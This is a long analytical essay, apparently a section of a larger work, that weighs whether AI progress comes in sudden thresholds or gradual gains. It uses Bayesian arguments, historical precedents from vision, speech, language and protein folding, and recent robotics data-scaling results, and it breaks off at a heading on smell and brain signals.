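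Their strongest evidence comes from tasks where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In medicine, a tool from the software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the answer.

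They also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. In both cases, better performance produced better data, which improved performance again. This loop took a few hours for AlphaZero but two decades for driverless cars, because each round of driving had to be safe enough for public roads.

A company has to know $p$ before it can compare it with a threshold. To be 95% confident that serious crashes happen in fewer than one ride in two million, it would need about six million rides without one. That would have taken Waymo more than 11 years at its May 2023 pace, and would take 15 weeks at its February 2026 pace. In a field where failures are this rare, much of the delay comes from finding out how good the system already is, and no architecture can remove all of that delay.

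Brooks divides the process differently and reaches an even slower timetable. New ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. A gold rush often follows, with major refinements every six months or so, and people mistake that pace for the speed of the whole process. Brooks thinks software then typically needs another twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware longer. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (Brooks, 2025), he says one of his own ideas, now used in drones and mobile robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

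These examples are all technologies that eventually succeeded, chosen by someone who already held the view, so they are better evidence that long delays are common than that they are inevitable. If Brooks is right about the gold rush, both views of AI progress can be based on accurate observations, because people will see a threshold if they measure from the first convincing demonstration and decades of gradual work if they measure from the original idea.

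But software assistants have spread far faster than this. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users within four years of its release. Alphabet owns both Waymo and the Gemini assistant. In October 2026 its chief executive said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), while Waymo, a much older project, was operating in 15 cities.

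The threshold formula explains most of the difference. People who ask an assistant for a recipe or a draft letter read the answer before using it, so a failure usually does very little harm, and they have already paid for the phone. Programmers can run the code they get and throw away what doesn't work. Even Brooks, who is usually sceptical of fast change, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over the previous year or so.

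Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That is a good reason to distrust user counts, but the figures are more than two years old and predate nearly all of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts that reliability and institutions slow adoption, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact.

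Brooks's estimate of twenty years for software therefore looks too long for assistants whose mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, but still reasonable for software that requires a hospital or bank to rebuild its procedures. Forecasters who consider only when a model will be good enough will tend to expect the first kind too late and the second too early.

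## How the three precedents were chosen

The fourth premise of the threshold claim is that AlexNet, wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-3 are typical of how modalities develop. But people remember these three because they looked like jumps, so they are much weaker evidence than a random sample would be.

### Picking cases for their jumps

Suppose a forecaster is choosing between two views. On the threshold claim, every field that becomes usable shows a jump. On the gradual view, 30% of fields do. The forecaster picks three fields at random and finds a jump in each. This result favours the threshold claim by

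$$\frac{P(\text{three jumps}\mid\text{threshold claim})}{P(\text{three jumps}\mid\text{gradual view})}=\frac{1}{0.3^3}\approx 37$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the forecaster's starting odds by this ratio. Someone who gave the threshold claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now give it odds of 37 to 4, or about 90%.

Now suppose the forecaster looks through 20 fields and reports three that jumped. Finding at least three is still certain under the threshold claim, but it is also 96% likely under the gradual view, which predicts about six jumps among 20 fields. The likelihood ratio is only 1.04, so the probability of the threshold claim rises from 20% to just under 21%.

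A forecaster can pick a biased set of examples without meaning to, because textbooks and news reports favor sudden successes, which make better stories than a decade of small gains. To recover the missing evidence, the forecaster has to include fields that get little coverage. One randomly chosen field without a jump would refute the strict claim that every field has one. For a softer version that expects jumps in 90% of fields, the same finding would cut its odds against the gradual view by a factor of seven, since the softer version gives a field without a jump a 10% chance and the gradual view gives it 70%.

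### Naming the milestone afterwards

A fairly chosen field can still mislead if the forecaster picks its milestone later. Speech has at least four candidates: the deep acoustic models of 2011 and 2012, Deep Speech 2 in 2015, wav2vec 2.0 in 2020 and Whisper in 2022. If each has an independent 30% chance of looking like a jump, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.7^4 = 76\%$$

With the six candidates for language, the gradual view gives an 88% chance that at least one looks like a jump. If all three fields had four candidates each, the chance of an apparent jump in every field would be $0.76^3$, or 44%. The evidence for the threshold claim would then fall from 37:1 to about 2.3:1, even if the fields were chosen at random.

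For speech, a 2011 Microsoft result would be a better choice than wav2vec 2.0 because it shows a much clearer jump. Microsoft researchers cut the word error rate on a telephone speech test from 27.4% to 18.5% by using a deep network in the acoustic model. However, choosing this result moves the threshold back nine years.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

The precedents also qualify for different reasons. AlexNet won a contest, wav2vec 2.0 reduced the need for transcripts, and GPT-3 led to a general-purpose product. Applying each standard to all three modalities gives quite different lists:

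| Meaning of "threshold" | Vision | Speech | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win on a standard test | AlexNet, 2012 | Deep acoustic models, 2011 | BERT, 2018 |
| Good results from few labels | SimCLR, 2020 | wav2vec 2.0, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 |
| Mass-market product | Photo search, about 2013 | Siri, 2011 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

SimCLR, a Google method for learning from unlabelled images, did better than AlexNet on ImageNet with 1% of the labels, which makes it the closest counterpart to wav2vec 2.0 in vision. Yet few people would say that vision became usable in 2020, because companies had been selling vision systems for years. No row contains all three of the usual precedents. The order of the modalities also varies, with speech first in two rows and all three arriving in the same year in the other.

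### Counting linked cases as independent

Multiplying three factors of 0.3 assumes that the cases are independent. But wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-3 came out within weeks of each other, and both pretrain a transformer on unlabelled data. If they count as one case, the ratio falls from 37 to 11. AlexNet is linked to both, since all three needed GPUs. If cheap, fast chips explain all three jumps, they count as a single case, and the ratio is 3.3.

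Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Should attention be all we need?* that a field loses a check on its results when it adopts one architecture everywhere, because scientists trust a result more when several different methods lead to it. They also argue that an architecture can spread partly because researchers have already built the software, hardware and know-how for it. They cite experiments in which convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large image datasets after borrowing some of the transformers' design improvements. The transformer's spread therefore makes it look more necessary than it was.

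A defender can argue from the link that if one architecture works for every kind of signal, it might open up the next modality too. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* describes the Vision Transformer of 2021, which cuts an image into small squares and treats them like words. Its design was nearly identical to the original transformer's, and it classified images with over 90% accuracy. By early 2022, convolutional networks without transformers barely made the top ten on ImageNet.

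This is good evidence that the transformer is versatile, but it did not make vision usable, since people had already been searching their photographs with convolutional networks for about eight years. The argument also changes the forecast, because if the right architecture already exists, when the next modality arrives depends on data, compute and engineering, as the gradual view holds.

### Six more fields

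The wider sample of six fields below helps to separate the premises that performance jumped, that one architecture caused the jump, and that the jump made the technology usable. These fields are famous too, so they probably overstate how often jumps happen. They are a better test of the other two premises, because picking a field for its jump does not settle what caused it.

**Machine translation.** Google Translate had more than 500 million users in early 2016, when it still translated phrase by phrase using statistics. That September, Google announced a neural system built from LSTMs with attention. In human comparisons on several major language pairs, it made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system. This was a real jump in quality, but the service was already widely used. The transformer overtook the LSTM design nine months later.

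**Go.** Before AlphaGo, experts thought a program that could beat a top professional was at least ten years away, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In earlier tests it had won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Go has about $10^{170}$ possible positions, compared with $10^{47}$ for chess, so brute-force search was hopeless. AlphaGo used convolutional networks to suggest moves and judge positions, reinforcement learning to improve them, and a search method that Go programs had used since 2006. The large jump came from combining these methods. Players could download similarly strong programs about two years later.

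Physics-based weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade. In late 2022, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GraphCast both beat the European weather centre's leading single forecast on most of the measures tested. GraphCast did better on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. Pangu-Weather is a transformer, while GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a grid. They appeared within two months of each other and were trained on the same 39 years of weather records, which suggests the records mattered more than either design. Weather forecasts had also been useful for decades before these models appeared.

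**Image generation.** One common measure compares generated images with real photographs, and lower scores are better. In 2018, BigGAN cut the best score on small ImageNet pictures from 18.7 to 7.4, mostly by scaling up an existing kind of network. In 2021, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, cut it from about 6 to 3. Mass use began in 2022, four years after the largest jump in quality, with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which generate images from text descriptions. By that September, 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2. Diffusion is a training recipe that works with both convolutional networks and transformers.

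**Video generation.** When the startup Runway opened its Gen-2 model to the public in mid-2023, its clips lasted about four seconds. OpenAI previewed Sora the following February with clips of up to a minute, then released it in December 2024. Sora combined diffusion with a transformer, as researchers had already done for images in 2022. OpenAI's examples improved greatly as training compute rose 32-fold. Clip length increased suddenly, but scale probably explains much of the increase, and the public waited ten months for the product.

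**Protein structure prediction.** This is the strongest case for the threshold claim. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs every two years on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Its main score is roughly the percentage of the chain that a program puts in the right place. In the hardest category, where no similar structure is known, Bouatta and colleagues give these median scores for the best entry:

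| Contest | Best median score | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 | an academic group |
| 2018 | 58.9 | AlphaFold |
| 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

### How well AlphaFold 2 fits the claim

The size of the jump depends on the scale, as it did for AlexNet. The score rose by 18.9 points from 2016 to 2018 and by 28.1 from 2018 to 2020. At the earlier pace, the second rise would have taken three years instead of two, so the discontinuity is one year. If we instead measure the distance from a perfect score of 100, the discontinuity is 4.1 years on the logarithmic scale, the same as AlexNet's, and 11.7 years on the reciprocal scale.

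These figures leave out part of the progress, because the first AlphaFold had already sped up the trend. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, estimates that it roughly doubled the recent rate of progress. At half the pace of 2016 to 2018, the field would have reached a score of 87 in about 2026, six years later than it did. In 2019, AlQuraishi thought average scores of about 85 were conceivable in roughly five years if the faster trend continued, but AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020.

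Much of its success also came from its architecture. Both versions of AlphaFold compare a protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so paired mutations are clues to the protein's shape. The first version used these clues to predict distances between amino acids, and then a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

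AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape directly, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain:

1. The network keeps one table of the related proteins and another of every pair of amino acids in the target.
2. In each of 48 blocks, it uses attention and other operations to pass information between the tables. Some of these operations work on three amino acids at a time, because the distances between them must be able to form a triangle.
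3. A second part of the network turns the tables into positions in space.
4. The network takes its own output as a new input several times and refines it.

AlphaFold 2's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best entry. Its rivals could use the same public structures and protein sequences, so data alone cannot explain the gap. Jumper and colleagues also improved accuracy considerably by having an early version of the network predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences, then training a new copy on the most confident predictions as well as on real structures. The architecture could already reach high accuracy without this step.

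The third premise also holds. DeepMind released the program and hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021, and more than 200 million structures a year later. Biologists could use them without waiting for another invention. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods in the 2024 contest used some version of AlphaFold. Accuracy on single proteins had barely changed since 2020, probably because laboratory measurements are imprecise.

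The gradual view can still explain the timing. AlQuraishi traces the first AlphaFold's main ideas to about a decade of academic work, which became practical only once biologists had sequenced enough proteins. AlphaFold 2 also had about 175,000 known structures to learn from. Far fewer are known for RNA. Deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA's shape in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of structures is the most likely reason. The structures of antibodies bound to their targets also remain difficult to predict, probably because the two molecules have no shared evolutionary history to provide clues. A forecaster who expected AlphaFold 2's design alone to solve these related problems would have been wrong.

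The six fields compare as follows:

| Field | Did performance jump? | Did one architecture cause it? | Did the jump make it usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Yes, 2016 | Partly | No, it was already in mass use |
| Go | Yes, 2016 | No, a combination did | Partly, within two years |
| Weather forecasting | Yes, mainly in speed and cost | No, two designs did similarly well | No, it was already in use |
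| Image generation | Yes, 2018 | No, mostly scale | No, mass use came in 2022 |
| Video generation | Yes, 2024 | Partly | Partly |
| Protein structure | Yes, 2020 | Largely | Yes |

Only protein structure prediction fits all three premises. Suppose 60% of fields would fit if a cautious version of the threshold claim were true, and 20% if the gradual view were true. One fit among six fields then favours the gradual view by about 11 to 1. These judgements are debatable, and counting Go as a second fit would reduce the ratio to 1.8 to 1.

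### Jumps in other technologies

A base rate requires a larger set of cases. AI Impacts applied the method it used for AlexNet to 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic:

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and a clear break from the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

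One jump in the last row came from nuclear weapons, which delivered roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

These shares are too high for technology in general, because the project was looking for jumps. It asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts says the collection is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The shares also cover whole histories, some centuries long. Only 1.4% of new records brought a jump of the kind in the last row, and that figure is a better guide to whether the next advance in a field will be a jump.

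The two AI trends were the one that includes AlexNet and the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. Neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. By this standard AlexNet, the best of the three precedents, doesn't count as a jump, so the threshold claim needs a much lower bar for what counts as one.

The type of measurement mattered too. Eleven of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had a jump of at least 100 years. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, had a jump that large. Six is a small sample, but the pattern may also hold for AI, where a benchmark score is like a single feature and usefulness is closer to the purpose.

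The same investigation partly supports the defender's case, because some jumps began a period of faster progress, as AlexNet did in vision. The airspeed record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when it jumped by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at that rate. It then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, so a forecaster who measured only the jump would miss most of its effect.

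### Jumps in AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks come closer to a random sample, because researchers can collect their histories in bulk. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used a clustering program to sort 1,079 histories of record scores in vision and language by shape:

| Shape | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
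| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The threshold claim predicts the last shape, which is the rarest. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet, the dataset behind the contest AlexNet won, as their example of continuous growth. Still, the rarest shape's 22% share is far from negligible, and they conclude that benchmark progress is rather unpredictable and prone to bursts.

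The figure is rough. The program scaled every history to the same height, so a burst on one benchmark might be a small gain in absolute terms. The database held only about a third of record results, and missing results can make steady progress look abrupt. A benchmark can also stay flat because few people are working on it. On the other hand, the survey left out histories with fewer than five records, which could exclude a benchmark that one system solved almost immediately.

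Saturation also distorts the record, because a benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer reliably separate the top five models. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those over five. Larger test sets saturated less, but keeping the questions private made no clear difference. Scores that rise steeply and then flatten can look like a completed threshold, even if models keep improving in ways the test cannot detect.

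### Whether three cases are close to a census

The defender's best reply is that there are only a few modalities, unlike benchmarks or bridges, and that vision, speech and language are the main ones AI has brought into everyday use. The three cases would then be nearly the full set, so nobody would have picked them because they showed jumps.

This answers the first objection well, because a forecaster who listed the major modalities in 2010, before any of the three systems existed, would very likely have chosen the same three. The hypothetical search through 20 fields would no longer apply, and three real jumps would again be strong evidence.

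But listing the modalities does not settle which milestone to use for each. Vision includes both recognising and generating images, which became widely used about nine years apart, and the dates for audio span more than a decade. The modalities are also still linked. Ott and colleagues note that researchers took convolutional networks from vision to text and later brought transformers from text to vision, so each field's success made the next one's more likely.

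A census also has to count the failures, and wav2vec 2.0 barely beat the earlier trend in English speech recognition. If vision and language count as jumps and speech does not, the strict threshold claim is false. The softer version, under which each field has a 90% chance of a jump, gives this result a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 8.1%. The gradual view, under which that chance is 30%, gives it $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$, or 6.3%. The census therefore favours the softer claim over the gradual view by only 1.3 to 1, even if we treat the three histories as independent.

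Even a complete list of past modalities is a small sample for predicting the next one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. It gives 80% if all three past modalities jumped and 60% if only two of them did. Both figures depend on the assumption that the next modality is like the last three, which is the fifth premise of the threshold claim.

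## Whether the pattern carries over to robots, touch, smell and brain signals

The fifth premise of the threshold claim is that the next modality will resemble vision, speech and language. Many forecasters, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expect robot control to come next. It differs from the earlier three because a robot has to handle objects as well as recognise them, and people handle objects partly by touch. In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the analogy fails because of this difference.

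### Brooks's argument

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, begins with the reasoning he attributes to companies that build humanoid robots. End-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to output, transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. A company should therefore be able to record people using their hands, train a network on the recordings and get a dexterous robot. Tesla and the robot maker Figure are trying this with video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks objects in four steps:

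1. Each of the three successes relied on a front end, meaning processing that engineers designed before the main learning began. Speech recognisers cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands. Image networks arrange pixels in a grid and use convolution, so a cat looks the same to them in any corner. Language models break text into tokens and turn each token into a list of numbers.
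2. These front ends grew out of older technology for recording a signal and sending it to other people, such as telephones, cameras and writing. If a listener could understand a compressed phone call, engineers knew that the call still contained everything needed to recognise the words.
3. Touch has no such tradition. People have never had a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it, or replay it to someone else.
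4. Human dexterity depends on touch, so video of hands is the wrong data.

Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hand, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes a film from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

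Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a stake in this prediction, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it should keep making them when humanoids are coming.

### How well the steps hold

The first step is the weakest. wav2vec 2.0 learned from the raw waveform, without the frequency bands that Brooks describes. People designed its convolutional layers, but training determined which patterns they respond to. The Vision Transformer later classified images well without convolution's built-in treatment of position. Brooks also says that the lists of numbers representing tokens are produced separately, before the main training, but GPT-3 learned them together with its other parameters.

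A network can therefore learn much of its own front end if it has enough data. But Whisper and many other speech models still use hand-designed spectrograms, which suggests that a well-designed front end reduces how much a network has to learn from data. This should help most in fields with little data, such as touch.

The second and third steps hold up better, mainly because a tradition of recording leaves an archive. For example, wav2vec 2.0 used 53,000 hours of speech that people had recorded for others to hear, but no comparable collection of touch recordings exists.

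Researchers have started to build the tools for one. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, which fixes a robot hand to a glove about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on their joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Another MIT invention, GelSight, films the dent that an object makes in a soft pad. Its output is a video, so an ordinary image network can process it. Neither device captures everything a hand feels.

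The match experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the fourth step needs. The woman still lit the match, though losing touch in her fingertips made her slow and clumsy. But unlike a robot, she had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with full sensation.

Robots provide a more direct test. Brooks pointed to fifteen challenges from his colleague Benjie Holson that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, the startup Physical Intelligence reported that its fine-tuned model had solved a series of very difficult tasks in what it called the "Robot Olympics". The company's models receive camera images and the positions of the robot's joints but no touch signal, so many useful jobs may need less touch than Brooks thinks. Holson observed that robots can fold towels well with vision alone, because the folds need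 only be accurate to a few centimetres.

Finer work shows a different pattern. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes as turning vision and language into motor control, can operate a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own test results with that hand:

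| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in fits Brooks's argument, since people usually find the start of a thread by feel. But the gap could also exist only because lining up a thread takes more precision. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test the same robot with and without touch data.

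### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots lack data of every kind. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he explains that he measured the shortage by estimating how long one person would take to read the text developers use to train large language models, and got about 100,000 years. At 240 words a minute without a break, that is 12.6 trillion words.

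The same yardstick gives a less discouraging result for older language models. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text would take roughly 50 years to read, and the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 about 1,700. Robot datasets can be converted into years too, by adding up their hours:

| Training data | Years of non-stop reading or recording |
|---|---|
| EgoScale, human video (February 2026) | 2.4 |
| GEN-0, handling of objects (November 2025) | 31 |
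| GPT-2, text (2019) | about 50 |
| GEN-1, handling of objects (April 2026) | 57 |
| GPT-3, text (2020) | about 1,700 |
| Goldberg's estimate for large language models | 100,000 |

By this measure, the largest robot dataset in the table is about the size of GPT-2's, one thirtieth of GPT-3's and less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. The comparison is imperfect because an hour of handling objects contains far more raw numbers than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Goldberg also expects robots to need more data than language models because their task is harder.

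Goldberg doubts the usual ways of closing the gap. Ordinary video does not record people's exact movements in three dimensions. Robots have learned to run and do backflips in simulation, but simulation has worked poorly for skilled use of the hands. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot like a puppet, and eight hours of tedious work yields eight hours of data.

Goldberg's preferred answer is to sell robots that already work. Engineers would use conventional methods to make a robot good enough for one job, and it would collect data while earning money. Waymo's taxis do this, as do the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. This is close to the gradual view, because each deployment helps pay for the data used in the next improvement.

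The startup Generalist collects data another way, by giving people cheap wearable devices that record their hands as they work in homes, warehouses and factories. An hour of data still takes an hour to record, but no robot is needed, and the work is often useful in itself. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Five months later, the total exceeded 500,000 hours.

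At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need almost 1,700 years to match Goldberg's figure. If its collection kept growing by 85% every five months, it would match GPT-3's training data in a little over two years and Goldberg's figure in about five. At $10 an hour, the full 100,000 years of data would cost about $9 billion, which is large but not prohibitive. The gap is a good reason to reject forecasts that useful humanoids will arrive in one or two years, which was Goldberg's main aim, but it is weaker support for his view that they are more than ten years away.

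### Generalist's thresholds

Generalist makes the most explicit threshold claims in robotics. It reports thresholds in GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, each referring to something different.

Generalist described a "phase transition" in model size with GEN-0. It trained networks of several sizes to predict the next movement in recordings of people handling objects. A network with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data. Networks with 6 billion and 7 billion parameters kept improving, and the larger one did better. The company measured prediction error on a task left out of training, so the result does not show a jump in how often a robot succeeds.

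The result also doesn't locate a sharp threshold, because the comparison includes no models between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, and a gradual change across that range would look the same. The random-seed experiments on small transformers also showed that one run at each size can put a threshold in the wrong place. Even if the transition is real, it is a capability threshold in scale within one family of networks.

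Generalist found that, for a large enough model, error on a new task fell steadily as pretraining data grew, following a scaling law. More pretraining data also raised the success rate in blind comparisons on real robots.

GEN-1, from April 2026, is better evidence of a jump in performance. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
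|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result needed about an hour of data from the robot itself. The model folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier systems. Failures fell from 36 in 100 to one in 100 within five months, which Generalist says makes some jobs commercially viable.

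The company chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Whether 99% is enough depends on the cost of a failure, as the deployment formula implies. A badly folded box costs very little, but a dropped phone could wipe out the profit from many successful attempts.

GEN-1's gain also had many sources. Generalist credits more data, more compute, better pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, and says "system" is a more accurate word for GEN-1 than "model". This supports the gradual view's explanation of the gain, even though the gain came suddenly. The company also credits GEN-0 to a new architecture, which fits the threshold view better. But it has not shown how an older design would do with the same data, so outsiders can't tell how much the architecture contributed.

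The closest parallel to GPT-3 came in August 2026. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a robot can attempt a task without further training after a person demonstrates it once, for 3 to 12 seconds. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small updates to the model's parameters, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%.

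Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a robot that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush and then also used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it lifted the blocks and tipped them into the bowl. Li reports that Ted Xiao, a roboticist who had worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, said the sudden leap in ability reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time.

Generalist writes that "past a certain threshold of pretraining, the cost of adaptation becomes negligible", but its account of the eight months of training describes a more gradual change. The model first needed hundreds of updates to learn a new task, then tens, then one, and finally none. The last step matters a great deal to users, who no longer have to train anything, but it continued an existing trend. The company did not change the architecture to produce this ability, though it made other design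 changes during those months.

### Human video and steady gains

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of more data more clearly, because the team varied the amount of data while keeping the design fixed. The team, mostly at Nvidia, collected 20,854 hours of video from cameras on people's heads. Software estimated the position of the wrists and fingers in each frame, which partly answers Goldberg's objection that video lacks exact movements. The network learned to predict those movements, then trained on a small number of demonstrations by a real robot.

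The error in predicting human movements closely followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$$

where $L$ is the error and $D$ is the amount of human video. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula works if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data removes about 0.002. Even on this reading, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then. That is only six times as much data as Generalist had in April 2026.

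Zheng and colleagues tested the robot on rolling up a shirt, separating and sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. They gave partial credit for unfinished attempts. The average score rose with every increase in human video, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The network received images from three cameras but no touch signal, so these results also count against the strongest form of Brooks's argument. But for most tasks the team ran only ten trials with each of two trained copies of the network, and an average of 0.71 means the robot still left many attempts unfinished.

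Later work found the same trend. *Motus2* (2026) reports a similar straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data for video from paired cameras, between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (October 2026) varied the amount of data for a humanoid that both walks and handles objects. A twentyfold increase cut the error by 35.5% on one test set and 40.6% on another, compared with 37% from the EgoScale formula. *λ0* (2026) appears to describe the same humanoid experiment, so it adds little independent support.

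*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (November 2026) linked more training video to a higher rate of complete success on real robots. Its developers trained the same design on five amounts of human video, from none to 7,831 hours, keeping the robot data and number of training steps fixed. Across four tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate rose with every increase in video. If the video made no difference, five distinct results would fall in this order by chance once in 120 times.

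None of these experiments shows a point where robots suddenly begin to work, but they cover a limited range, and a threshold could lie beyond it. Most of the smaller GPT-3 models, for example, gave little sign that larger ones would be able to do arithmetic. The experiments do show that current designs still improve with more data, so a forecaster doesn't have to assume that progress in robotics requires a new design.

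### Unseen tasks

For a general-purpose robot, success on unfamiliar tasks matters more than a high score on a few rehearsed ones. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) claims "a step-change in generalization". The company says the model can combine skills it learned separately, much as a language model that has learned French and a data format can write French in that format.

In one test, the robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had not deliberately included in training. With a single instruction, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a second model on those spoken instructions, and with that model the robot could work without the person.

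In another test, a robot with two heavy industrial arms succeeded 80% of the time at folding T-shirts, although the training data contained no laundry folding by that kind of robot. Ten experienced operators controlling the arms remotely, who had also never folded shirts with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

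It is hard to verify that a task is "unseen" in a dataset this large. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and related skills could appear elsewhere in the data under other labels. The company also ran these tests itself. The results are still impressive, but a success rate of 60% to 80% would be too low for most unsupervised work.

The improvement seems to come mainly from the training recipe. Ai, Amin and colleagues write in *π0.7* that they "do not aim to propose a new architecture", and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence considers the recipe decisive. During training, the model receives labels for how fast and how well the task in each recording was done and whether the recording contains a mistake. At run time, the operator asks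 for fast work of the highest quality with no mistakes.

These labels let the model learn from poor examples. On a laundry task, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model without the labels worse, while a model with them kept improving. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. A forecaster who watched only for new architectures would have missed the effects of both the labels and the variety of the data.

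Google DeepMind's robot models have also become better at adapting to unfamiliar robots. Google DeepMind (2026) tested two versions of its smaller model on types of robot that appeared only in the last stage of training. The second version learned faster and ended with a clearly higher success rate. Two versions are too few to show whether this was a sudden jump or part of a fast trend.

### Smell and brain signals

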